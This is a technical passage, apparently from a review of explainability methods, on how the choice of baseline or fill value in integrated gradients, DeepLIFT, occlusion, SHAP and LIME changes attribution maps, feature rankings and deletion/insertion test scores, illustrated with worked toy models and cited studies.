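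| Baseline | Highest first, shuffled values (lower is better) | Lowest first, similar person's values (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Average value at each position | 0.039 | 0.840 |
| 96 random people | 0.040 | 0.839 |
| Person with the least certain prediction | 0.048 | 0.796 |
| Standard reference genome | 0.049 | 0.753 |
| 96 samples of uniform random values | 0.055 | 0.779 |

Two other sets of artificial people, drawn from realistic frequencies, did about as well as the random people. The gaps in the first column are small, since scrambling positions in random order gave 0.481 and results varied by about 0.008 between networks. The baselines differ more clearly in the second column, where the reference genome's low score fits the blind spot at the baseline value. A position where both of a person's copies match the reference genome gets no credit, however informative the match is.

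The results also count against choosing a baseline for its neutral score. The person with the least certain prediction was the most neutral real example, but worked less well as a baseline than the average did. The average did not produce a neutral prediction, since most of the networks classified baselines near it as Puerto Rican. Rochefort-Boulanger and colleagues conclude that criteria from image models may not apply to genetics. Their results concern single positions rather than motifs, so they do not conflict with the advantage of shuffling in the earlier study.

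Shuffling can fail when a network receives more than DNA letters. The model in *Epigenetic conditioning improves sequence-based modeling of gene regulation across cell types* (2026) also reads DNA methylation, a chemical mark found mainly where a C precedes a G. Shuffling the letters moved these sites, so the methylation values no longer matched the sequence, and the integrated gradients maps showed spikes that were probably spurious. The researchers fixed this by computing two maps. For the letter map, they moved the methylation values to the new sites. For the methylation map, they kept the letters fixed and used a methylation baseline of 0.95 everywhere, which represents mostly inactive DNA. They judged the result by how clean and readable it was and did not use a test.

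A reference can also represent a specific alternative to compare the input with. *DARDN* (2024) studies sites where the protein CTCF binds to DNA in cancer, and its DeepLIFT reference contains the average DNA letter frequencies of sites where CTCF normally binds. The scores then show what distinguishes the cancer sites from the normal ones, so a motif common to both may receive little credit.

Researchers still use different references. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* (2026) uses 20 dinucleotide shuffles, while *EssTFNet* (2026), a model that predicts essential human genes, uses letter frequencies. The review *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025) found no consensus on how to choose a reference. The developer of tangermeme, which shuffles by default, doubts that anyone knows the best one, partly because there is no clear way to evaluate references.

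### The hidden zero in gradient times input

Multiplying the gradient by the input seems to avoid this choice, but it has a reference of zeros built in:

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ = (xᵢ − 0) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

For the contrast detector with the input (0, 1), this gives (0, 1), the same as a black baseline. After the usual normalisation of photographs, the implicit reference is the average colour instead. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* also lists layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which likewise passes credit backwards through a network, as a method with an implicit reference. Shrikumar and colleagues note that LRP's original rules are equivalent to gradient times input, up to a scaling factor and adjustments for numerical stability.

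In a ReLU network without constant terms, gradient times input equals integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. Scaling the input up from zero scales every activation by the same factor, so the same ReLUs stay on and the gradient does not change along the line. Constant terms break this equality. For ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input gives an input of 9.99 an attribution of 0 and an input of 10.01 an attribution of 10.01, although the output rises by only 0.01. DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 gives the second input an attribution of 0.01.

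A user can replace the implicit zero reference with another reference x′ by multiplying the gradient by x − x′. Shrikumar and colleagues did this in their DNA experiments, using letter frequencies as x′ so that every method had the same reference. The resulting attributions may still violate completeness. With the maximum-distance reference (1, 0), each pixel of the contrast detector gets an attribution of 1, for a total of 2, although the score rises by only 1.

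## How does the fill value change an occlusion map?

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT compare the input with a whole baseline image. Occlusion replaces one region of the input at a time and leaves the rest alone, so it needs only a fill value to write over that region. To make a map, software follows four steps:

1. Run the model on the input and record the score.
2. Cover a patch of the input with the fill value and run the model again.
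3. Subtract the new score from the original one. The drop is the patch's attribution.
4. Move the patch and repeat until it has been everywhere.

Sarpong and Commey write the drop for a patch p as

φₚ = f(x) − f(Pₚ(x))

where Pₚ(x) is the input with the fill value written over p. A negative drop means that covering the patch raised the score.

The user chooses the fill, the patch size and the stride, which is how many pixels the patch moves between runs. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) used a 29 by 29 pixel patch and a stride of 3 on 224 by 224 pixel images. The patch therefore has 66 positions in each direction, so one map requires 4,356 runs of the model.

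If patches overlap, the user also has to decide how to combine their drops. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) adds up the drops of all patches that cover a pixel, while *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) averages them. With a 5 by 5 patch and a stride of 1, 25 patches cover a pixel in the middle of the picture, but only one covers a corner pixel. Adding up the drops therefore makes the corners look less important than they are.

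### Which fills people use

Zeiler and Fergus used a grey square in 2013. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Zhou and colleagues replaced it with a patch of random pixels a year later. Fong and Vedaldi then described constant colours, noise and blur in one framework. Their mask m gives each pixel u a number between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept). With a constant colour μ, the new pixel value is

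m(u) × x(u) + (1 − m(u)) × μ

Noise replaces μ with a separate random number for each pixel. For blur, the mask controls how far the blur spreads at each pixel.

These fills are still in use. *Hide and Seek* (2026) lists black, the average colour of ImageNet, noise, blur and blurred noise. Its noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255, with negative values clipped to 0. Half of the noisy pixels are therefore black and the average value is about 8, so this fill is almost black.

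The word "zero" is ambiguous here too. The zero fill in *Hide and Seek* is black, but Agarwal and Nguyen's is grey, because zero is the average colour after the usual normalisation. Software can also produce this grey without anyone choosing it. RISE, a method related to occlusion, runs the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of a photograph and averages the masks, weighting each by the model's score for that copy. In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) point out that RISE multiplies the normalised photograph by the mask, which sets covered pixels to zero, the average colour.

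A fill can also behave differently from its description. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* adds weak noise to the normalised pixels under the patch and then clips them to between 0 and 1. Every pixel darker than average is negative after normalisation, so clipping sets it to the average colour. Pixels slightly brighter than average barely change. The paper acknowledges that the clipping matters more than the noise and that the patch hides only part of what it covers.

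### The contrast detector under occlusion

The table shows the drop in the score of the contrast detector, ReLU(x₂ − x₁), when a patch covers one pixel or both.

| Input | Fill | Patch on x₁ | Patch on x₂ | Patch on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark object, bright background (0, 1) | Black | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | White | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All black (0, 0) | Black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
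| | White | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| | Mid-grey | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

For the input (0, 1), occlusion with single-pixel patches gives the same maps as integrated gradients with the fill colour as the baseline. A pixel that already has the fill colour gets no credit because covering it changes nothing.

The all-black input has no contrast, so its score is 0. Covering the second pixel with white turns the input into (0, 1) and raises the score to 1, which gives that pixel an attribution of −1. Someone looking at the map would think that the second pixel had been lowering the score.

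One pixel gets −1 and the other gets 0, although both differ from white by the same amount, so the difference factor cannot explain this result. The −1 comes from the edge between the white patch and its black neighbour, which exists in neither the input nor an all-white picture. Integrated gradients with a white baseline gives both pixels 0, because every blend of an all-white and an all-black picture is a uniform grey (taking the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, as software usually does).

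An edge can also lower a score. If the model instead detected flat areas, with the score 1 − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the same white patch would reduce the score from 1 to 0, and the occlusion map would attribute the picture's flatness entirely to the second pixel.

Agarwal and Nguyen slid a grey patch of 53 by 53 pixels over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When the patch was outside the box around the object, the probability of the correct class still changed by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 when an image-generating model filled the patch to match its surroundings. This suggests that about half of the effect away from the object came from the grey square itself, not from the background it hid. In their examples, the grey patch produces a large blob of credit around the object.

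A generated fill can put back the evidence that was removed. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), the image generator rebuilt three rose hips from traces left at the border of the covered area.

### Half-covered and faded images

Occlusion and integrated gradients test a model on different kinds of unusual images. Integrated gradients with a black baseline uses faded copies of the photograph, with every object in place but fainter edges. Occlusion leaves the photograph unchanged except for one region, which is completely replaced and may have a sharp border. Integrated gradients therefore depends on how the model responds to faded photographs, while occlusion depends on how it responds to a filled region in an otherwise normal photograph.

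Occlusion also compares only two scores for each patch. Sarpong and Commey note that it measures what a patch adds when everything else is present and ignores every case where other regions are missing too. It therefore gives too little credit to features that can substitute for each other, like the two inputs of the saturated network in the first section, and changing the fill value will not fix this.

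The drops in score need not satisfy completeness either. Covering each pixel of the all-black input in turn with a white patch gives drops that add up to −1. Completeness would require a sum of 0, because the all-black and all-white pictures both score 0.

### How patch size interacts with the fill

In the last column of the table, the fill colour makes no difference because the patch covers both pixels and so removes the contrast. A patch this large cannot show how much each pixel contributed, however. Larger patches can therefore make a map less dependent on the fill, but also less detailed.

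Occluding patches rather than single pixels shrinks the blind spot for the fill colour. With a black fill, a patch is certain to score 0 only if all of its pixels are black. A black pixel next to a killer whale's white markings can therefore receive credit from patches that cover both, but the blind spot remains in the middle of a large black area.

Patch size also changes the map by itself. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) placed a tennis ball on a plain background and tried patches from 5 to 53 pixels wide. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels produced blank maps because they hid too little of the ball to change the score. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball, because a wider patch touches the ball at more positions. Along a row, a 53-pixel patch touches it at 71 positions, compared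 with 23 for a 5-pixel patch.

Some fills hide less as patches get smaller. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) divided images into segments and covered them in eight different ways, including single colours, random colours and each segment's own average colour. The average colour hid the least from the model, and hid even less when the segments were smaller. Small segments tend to have a nearly uniform colour already, so their average is close to the original. If a segment is a single pixel, this fill changes nothing. Blur has a related weakness because it removes fine detail but usually preserves a region's average colour, as *Hide and Seek* notes.

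### What happens when only the fill changes

The broadest comparison is in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, where Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) tested five fills on ImageNet classifiers:

- the average colour of the dataset
- pixels from a random training image
- a colour drawn from the photograph itself
- colours extended inwards from the surrounding pixels
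- content from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

They covered more and more patches in random order and averaged the probability of the original class over the whole sequence. A high average means that the model could still use what remained of the photograph. They then compared how much this average varied with each choice:

| Choice | Typical spread in the average probability |
|---|---|
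| Fill | 0.188 |
| Number of patches | 0.074 |
| Model | 0.055 |
| Shape of patches | 0.037 |

The choice of fill affected the score remaining after random covering about two and a half times as much as the number of patches did. This is not a measure of differences between maps, but it does affect how to read them. If a fill lowers the score wherever it is placed, every patch's drop includes an amount unrelated to what the patch covered. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary occlusion, which covers only one patch at a time.

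Although realistic, pixels from another training image made the score fall steeply, apparently because they contradicted the rest of the photograph. The diffusion fill preserved the score best. Constant colours worked better with a few large patches than with many small ones, while fills based on the surroundings worked better with small patches, which leave less to reconstruct.

The effect of a fill value also depends on how the model was trained. Blücher and colleagues covered patches with the average colour and compared two versions of ResNet-50 with the same architecture, only one of which was trained with a newer procedure that used heavily altered images. The standard version soon stopped predicting the original class, while the other kept predicting it confidently even with much of the photograph covered. We therefore can't judge whether a grey patch is neutral by how it looks.

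In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how fill colour affects attribution maps made with LIME, which covers random sets of regions and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. They made maps with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs. On a ResNet-50, maps of the same photograph made with different fill colours agreed little more than randomly generated maps did.

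The covered regions seem to affect the prediction by forming a pattern of their own. When Jain and colleagues blacked out random 16 by 16 pixel patches, the ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter of the image covered, most predictions had little to do with the photograph. Agarwal and Nguyen found a similar effect with grey. About 20.5% of LIME's covered images received one of three labels: jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). In one example, greying out random regions of the background reduced the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still visible. Covering part of the car with a single grey square reduced it only to 0.391.

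LIME covers about half of the regions at once, so these results overstate the problem for a single sliding patch. RISE also covers much of the image at once, and Brunke and colleagues found that its maps depend on the fill too. They used the same ResNet-50 and photographs to compare black, grey, white, the average colour and blur. In one photograph, the fill changed how many people the map highlighted. In another, the highlight moved between a bird's left wing and its feet. RISE's random masks are unlikely to explain these differences, because the photographs were chosen for having stable maps across repeated runs. However, they showed only four examples.

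Fills also differ in how much evidence they remove. Agarwal and Nguyen covered the whole bird in each of 1,000 photographs and checked how often Inception-v3 still named the correct species:

| Fill over the bird | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

A blurred or grey fill leaves the bird's outline visible, and the model may use it. An occlusion map with a blurred fill could therefore understate the bird's importance. The low figure for noise does not prove that noise removes the most evidence, because noise can also interfere with the model's use of the evidence that remains.

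The results for blur are less settled than the table suggests. Agarwal and Nguyen applied a blur with a width of 10 pixels to entire photographs and found that the correct class still had an average probability of 0.32. Brunke and colleagues chose the same width because they found it reduced the probability to about 0. Part of the gap may arise because the two groups used different trained copies of ResNet-50 and Agarwal and Nguyen included only photographs that their model classified correctly.

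The problem may be worse in medical images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that solid-colour fills create textures that real tissue does not have, and recommends using more plausible fills and several patch sizes.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and converts each one into a list of numbers called a token. Because it processes a set of tokens, software can drop the tokens for a region instead of painting over it. LIME maps made this way don't depend on a fill colour, but they can still be inaccurate. Jain and colleagues found, however, that a small vision transformer usually kept predicting the original class or a related one when tokens were missing. In tests by Blücher and colleagues, dropping tokens preserved about as much of the score as the diffusion fill did.

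Transformers do not respond consistently to painted fills. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) reports that ViT-B/16 often associated a uniformly coloured background with a particular class, so its experiments used blur for that model. ResNet-101 seemed to treat uniform colours as uninformative. This is compatible with the crossword puzzle predictions that Jain and colleagues saw with another ResNet, because a plain background lacks the grid of edges that scattered patches create.

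*OASIC* (2026) found that grey could be fairly harmless for another transformer, DINOv2. When grey covered part of an object, the model's attention stayed on the visible parts. Vegetation or rubble covering the same area disrupted that attention more. The study concerned objects hidden behind other things and did not compute occlusion maps.

The fill also affects tests that score attribution maps. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports a deletion score for a small vision transformer on images of semiconductor wafers of 0.221 when the fill is zeros and 0.693 when it is blur.

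Correcting the model's output may be easier than finding a neutral fill. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) applies a linear correction to the logits of covered inputs, which reduced the bias in its experiments. According to the paper, some types of model may need more than a linear correction, and nobody yet knows how the bias varies with architecture or training data.

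## How far does a change of baseline reorder the features?

People often read an attribution map as a ranking and look only at the few features that mattered most. A linear model with two features is enough to show that the baseline can reverse this ranking. Suppose the score is

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂

and the input is (1, 3), which scores 5. In a linear model, integrated gradients gives each feature its weight times its distance from the baseline, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

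| Baseline | Score at baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 | 1 × (3 − 0) = 3 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 | 1 × (3 − 2) = 1 |

The second feature ranks first with one baseline and last with the other. Both baselines score 0 and both maps add up to 5, so neither the near-zero test nor completeness is a reason to prefer one baseline. DeepLIFT gives the same numbers, and so does occlusion if it sets one feature at a time to its baseline value.

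### When two features swap places

In a linear model, the gap between the attributions of features i and j is

Aᵢ − Aⱼ = (wᵢxᵢ − wⱼxⱼ) − (wᵢx′ᵢ − wⱼx′ⱼ)

The first bracket depends only on the input, and the second only on the baseline. Feature i ranks above feature j when the first bracket is larger than the second. A new baseline therefore swaps the two features exactly when the first bracket lies between the old and new values of the second. In the example, the first bracket is 2 − 3 = −1 and the second goes from 0 to −4, so the two features swap.

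Even a large change of baseline keeps the features in the same order if wᵢx′ᵢ changes by the same amount for every feature. Two features are likely to swap if their attributions were already close, or if the new baseline changes wᵢx′ᵢ much more for one than for the other. For example, when the baseline goes from black (0) to white (1), the gap between two pixels' attributions changes by the difference between their weights. Pixels with equal weights keep their order, while a pixel with a large positive weight can easily change places with one that has a large negative weight.

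In a neural network, the average gradients also change with the baseline, so this condition is only a guide.

### Measuring agreement between two maps

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each attribution with its rank and measures how well the two sets of ranks agree. It is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. Without ties, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of features and dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks. Kendall's tau looks at pairs of features instead. It is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap.

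Both measures cover the whole ranking, so they can hide a change at the top. Suppose a map has 1,000 features, and the top ten swap places with the features ranked 101 to 110. The two top-ten lists have nothing in common, but Spearman's correlation is still 0.999.

Top-k overlap avoids this problem by comparing only the k highest-ranked features. A common version, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Two top-ten lists that share five features have a similarity of 5/15, or 0.33. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) compares maps before and after small changes to the input. It uses a weighted version of overlap, the share of the second map's total absolute attribution that falls on the first map's top k features. Overlap also depends on the number of features. Two random top-three lists drawn from ten features share 0.9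 features on average, but lists drawn from 50,000 pixels would share almost none.

Many researchers take absolute values before they rank features, so sign changes need a separate count. Taking absolute values can also make two maps look more alike. Sundararajan and Taly showed this for two networks with the same baseline, where both maps were multiplied by the same difference between input and baseline, which kept their correlation high. With one network and two baselines, the maps have similar gradients instead, so a pixel with a steep gradient tends to rank high in both.

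All of these measures compare rankings of features. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings of attribution methods also depend heavily on the baseline, but that is a separate question.

### Changes of sign

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives an example in which changing the baseline flips the sign of every attribution. The model adds up four features, the input is (1, 2, 3, 4), and the method is SHAP, which uses background data as the baseline. With a background of zeros, the attributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a background of 100 random points between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93.

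The signed order is the same in both cases, as the swap condition predicts, because every weight is 1 and the background average is close to 5 for every feature. But all four signs flip, so the order by absolute value is reversed. The paper describes both sets of attributions as correct but the second as less intuitive. It adds that choosing zeros required knowing how the model works, and that users of real models usually don't know this.

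Morasso and colleagues found that changing the baseline can change the signs of attributions in trained networks. On synthetic data with two features, integrated gradients gave only positive attributions when the baseline lay among the data, but both positive and negative ones when it lay outside. In simulated brain images with 5,290 pixels, 53 of which carried information about the class, they saw the same contrast between a baseline chosen by their own criteria and a random one. They did not report rank correlations, so their experiments don't show how far the order of the features changes.

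The positive signs follow partly from how Morasso and colleagues choose a baseline. They look for the closest input, within the range of the data, that lies on the model's decision boundary. In a linear model, the shortest path to that boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight. The attribution is then proportional to the weight squared, which cannot be negative.

The baseline (−1, 2) in the opening example is the closest input to (1, 3) with a score of 0. Its attributions, 4 and 1, are the squares of the weights. If the user chose the baseline this way for every input, the first feature would rank above the second whenever the input's score was positive. With a baseline of zeros, the order depends on the input's own values, so one should not expect the two rankings to agree.

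### Redrawing the background data

Even two baselines built the same way can produce different feature rankings. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measured this on tabular data by keeping the trained model and the input fixed, drawing 100 training examples as background data, and repeating the draw five times.

In one case, a model confidently predicted that a loan applicant was a bad risk. Two runs shared none of their top three features for this prediction. The first run's were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and loan length, and the second's were savings, checking account status and credit history.

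How often the leading feature changed varied by dataset. It changed most often for a transformer model trained on Give Me Some Credit, a ten-feature dataset about borrowers, where it differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. Choosing the background examples with kernel thinning, the algorithm that Baniecki and colleagues used to pick representative samples, reduced this to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, about credit and diabetes, the most common leading feature came first in about 96–97% of runs.

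The attributions themselves had changed little. The distance between the full sets of attributions exceeded the study's threshold for disagreement in almost none of the comparisons. This would be expected if several features had nearly equal attributions, because a small change would then be enough to reorder them.

In the linear model, just redrawing the background sample can reorder the features. Suppose the features are independent and each feature's contribution, wᵢxᵢ, has standard deviation s in the training data. Redrawing 100 background examples typically changes the gap between two attributions by about 0.2s, so any pair with a smaller gap could easily swap. With 1,000 examples, the typical change falls to about 0.06s. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) likewise found steadier rankings with larger background samples, although it used only one dataset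 and one model.

The variation in explanations reported in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* comes partly from the background data and partly from SHAP's random sampling of feature combinations, which the researchers could not fully control. The paper also compares rerunning SHAP with retraining the models using new random seeds. On the smaller datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, while on the larger ones it generally changed them less.

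Replacing the training data with cluster centres gave steadier rankings, but they often differed from those obtained with the full training set. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, each top three was compared with the top three from the full training set. The disagreement exceeded a threshold based on randomly perturbed rankings in 89% of comparisons for cluster centres, against 6% for random samples. Getting the same top three features each time an analysis is repeated therefore does not show that another reasonable baseline would give them too.

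### Depression and brain recordings

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* found more stable rankings. Its networks distinguish 70 people with depression from 70 healthy people using electrical activity recorded at 19 places on the scalp, called channels. The researchers computed integrated gradients for 4,000 correctly classified two-second windows. They describe one baseline of zeros and another of Gaussian noise matched to the training data.

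The paper ranks the 19 channels and compares the rankings separately for each of five networks, trained on different splits of the participants. Kendall's tau was "consistently high", and Jaccard similarity for the top one, three and five channels varied little between networks. The values appear only in a chart. The results section also describes the baselines differently, as zeros and "subject-specific" baselines, so it is unclear exactly which comparison the chart shows.

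If the comparison was between zeros and matched noise, one reason to expect a stable ranking is that the researchers had normalised every channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both baselines therefore had the same average as the data in each channel. If the recorded values are roughly normally distributed, the average size of the difference factor (input minus baseline) is 0.80 with zeros and 1.13 with noise in every channel. Multiplying all the attributions by about 1.4 would not change their order.

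The second reason is that the researchers ranked the channels by absolute attributions averaged over 400 time points in each window, then over windows and people. Individual time points could change rank, or their attributions could even change sign, without affecting the channel ranking much.

Tau can be high even when the leading channel changes. If only the first and second of 19 channels swap places, tau is still 0.99. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* makes a similar point about Lorenz-63, a chaotic system with three variables. An attribution method can recover the full order well and still be inconsistent about the leading variable if the top two are close.

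The Lorenz-63 experiments compare methods that have a built-in zero baseline, such as gradient times input, with integrated gradients and SHAP, which use the system's average state. For all but one method, the sizes of the attributions had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with a reference calculated from the physical equations in the same way. The correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33 when the reference was constructed differently. Because the experiments don't vary the baseline within one method, these differences combine the effects of baseline and method and don't show how much reordering the baseline alone would cause.

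The brain-recording study's comparison of methods has the same difficulty. Integrated gradients had a tau of 0.93 with Grad-CAM, a method based on activations inside the network, but DeepSHAP's tau with the other methods was only 0.36 to 0.44. DeepSHAP is related to DeepLIFT and used 40 training samples as baselines in this study. Its different ranking could come from those baselines, its rules for passing credit backwards through the network, or both.

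### Photographs

A photograph has far more features than a brain recording has channels, and many pixels have nearly equal attributions. A toy example gives a sense of how much a constant baseline can matter. Suppose that pixels are equally likely to have any brightness from 0 to 1. The model is linear, and its weights are random, positive as often as negative, and unrelated to brightness. The correlation between the attributions with a black baseline and those with a baseline of brightness c is then

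(1/3 − c/2) / √(1/3 × (1/3 − c + c²))

This is the ordinary correlation between the attributions themselves, not between their ranks.

| Brightness of the second baseline | Correlation with the black-baseline map |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.45 (close to the average of ImageNet photographs) | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 (white) | −0.50 |

Changing the baseline from black to dark grey makes little difference to the map, but changing it to white gives a map that is negatively correlated with the black-baseline map (−0.50). If the weights follow a normal distribution, taking absolute values raises this correlation to about 0.04, so the two maps would look almost unrelated instead of opposed. Real photographs will give different numbers because neighbouring pixels are similar and a network's gradients also change with the baseline.

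*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) provides indirect evidence of reordering in real networks. It tests integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18 and reports DiffID, a score that combines an insertion test with a deletion test. The score was 0.156 with a baseline of zeros, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Myana and colleagues note that tests of this kind depend only on the feature ranking. If the test stayed the same, the three baselines must have ranked the pixels differently.

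The score does not show how many pixels changed rank, and it also depends on the attribution method. The paper's variant of integrated gradients, which follows a different path from the baseline to the input, varied by only 0.032 across the three baselines, compared with 0.147 for the standard method. The LIME maps that Jain and colleagues made with different fill colours suggest a larger effect, although LIME covers many regions at once.

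### Why concept scores may be steadier

The strongest evidence for stable rankings concerns concepts, such as stripes, rather than pixels. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) applies integrated gradients to the activations of a layer inside the network. It represents a concept as the layer's average activations for example images of the concept minus its average activations for random images. An image's concept score is a weighted sum of the layer's attributions, with more weight on channels that match the concept and on places where the concept appears.

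One study compared three baselines for a layer's activations: all zeros, the average activations of random images, and Gaussian noise around that average. It tested seven layers in each of three image classifiers, using five pairs of concepts and classes, such as stripes for zebras, with 200 images per pair. For each baseline, it ranked the images by concept score. The average Spearman correlation with the ranking for zeros was 0.980 to 0.988 for the average activations and 0.969 to 0.980 for noise.

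These rankings order images by one concept, not features within an image. In a linear model, changing from one fixed baseline to another changes a feature's attribution by the same amount in every image, so the order of the images by that feature would stay the same even if the features within each image changed order. A correlation near 1 is therefore much easier to get here than in a comparison of pixels within an image.

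Concept scores may still be steadier than pixel scores for other reasons:

- Each score adds up many attributions, so opposite changes can cancel.
- Zero has a clearer meaning inside the network. After a ReLU, it usually means that a unit did not detect its pattern, whereas a black pixel can be part of the object.
- Some of the calculation does not involve the baseline. The direction that represents the concept and the map of where it appears are the same for all three baselines.

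The average difference between the noise-baseline and zero-baseline scores grew from 0.008 in the earliest layer tested to 0.047 in the last, although the rank correlation stayed around 0.97. De Santis and colleagues link this growth to the larger concept scores in later layers.

*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) used a black image and a white image as baselines, but also measured concepts inside the network. On ImageNet, the two baselines gave consistent results. The images have opposite pixel values, but neither contains stripes or a basketball, so they may produce similar activations in later layers. On simple synthetic pictures of coloured bars, however, the range of concept scores varied with the baseline. The paper doesn't give rank correlations for either result.

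### When to expect a different order

Changing the baseline is likely to reorder features only slightly when the two baselines have similar average values, or when each feature is an average over many measurements, as with the channels of a brain recording. It is likely to reorder individual pixels much more when two constant baselines differ greatly in brightness. Even a minor change, such as a new random sample of training data, can reorder features that are nearly tied.

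The set of top-ranked features is least likely to change when a wide gap in attribution separates it from the rest. In a linear model, the top ten features remain the top ten if the new baseline changes the gap between every pair of features by less than the original gap between the tenth and eleventh, though their order can still change.

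## Can deletion and insertion tests show which baseline is best?

When two baselines rank the features differently, researchers usually use deletion and insertion tests to check each ranking against the model. A deletion test removes the highest-ranked features first and records how quickly the model's score falls. An insertion test starts with every feature removed, restores the highest-ranked ones first and records how quickly the score rises. But a model needs a number in every input slot, so both tests must replace the removed features with a fill value. Anyone who uses these tests to choose a baseline must therefore also choose a fill value, which is a very similar decision.

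### How the tests work

A deletion test ranks the d features of an input x by attribution, replaces the top one with its fill value and runs the model. It then replaces the top two, the top three and so on, until nothing of the input is left. The deletion score is the average over these runs:

Deletion = (1/d) × Σₖ f(x with its top k features replaced), for k = 1 to d

*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes the same quantity as the area under a curve. The smaller it is, the better the map identified the features that matter. For insertion, a larger value is better:

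Insertion = (1/d) × Σₖ f(fill image with the top k features of x restored), for k = 1 to d

Some researchers track the class's probability, while others track its logit or the model's accuracy over a whole dataset. For photographs, software usually removes many pixels per step to save time.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that restoring the top k of d features gives the same image as removing the d − k lowest-ranked ones. An insertion test therefore produces the same images, in reverse order, as a deletion test that removes the lowest-ranked features first.

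### Each fill value favours the matching baseline

A linear model shows how the choice of fill can decide the result. If the weights are wᵢ and the fill values are rᵢ, replacing feature i lowers the score by

wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

whatever has happened to the other features. The score falls fastest if the features with the largest drops go first. But wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) is also the attribution that integrated gradients gives with r as its baseline. No ranking can get a better deletion score than the one whose baseline equals the fill. The same holds for insertion, because restoring a feature raises the score by the same amount.

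In the previous section's example, f = 2x₁ + x₂ with the input (1, 3), x₂ ranks first with the baseline (0, 0), while x₁ ranks first with (−1, 2). The table shows the test results for both rankings with both fills.

| Fill | Baseline behind the ranking | Scores as features are removed | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 2, 0 | 1 | 4 |
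| (0, 0) | (−1, 2) | 3, 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| (−1, 2) | (0, 0) | 4, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Each baseline's map scores better when the test uses that baseline as the fill. This also holds for the contrast detector. For the input (0, 1), the black-baseline map scores better than the white-baseline map when the fill is black, and worse when it is white.

Tests that average over several fills still favour some baselines over others. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) averages its results over a black fill and a blurred one, because replacing pixels with one flat colour can create artificial edges. In a linear model, averaging over two fills has the same effect as using a single fill halfway between them, as with averaged baselines, so the test favours a baseline at that midpoint.

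*Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations* skips the attribution method and searches directly for the removal order with the best test score, guaranteeing a nearly optimal result. Such an order is a good indication of which removals lower the model's score most under a given fill, but whether that is what a user wanted to know depends on the fill.

Deep networks are not linear, so the matching baseline might not rank first in practice. The experiments below show how far the pattern holds for these networks.

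### Tests on photographs

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared its baselines on 1,000 photographs that the network classified correctly. It ranked the pixels with each baseline, then removed increasing numbers of the top-ranked ones. One version of the test replaced the removed pixels with the mean, and the other replaced them with pixels from a blurred copy of the photograph, using the same blur width as the blurred baseline (σ = 20). A random ranking served as a control.

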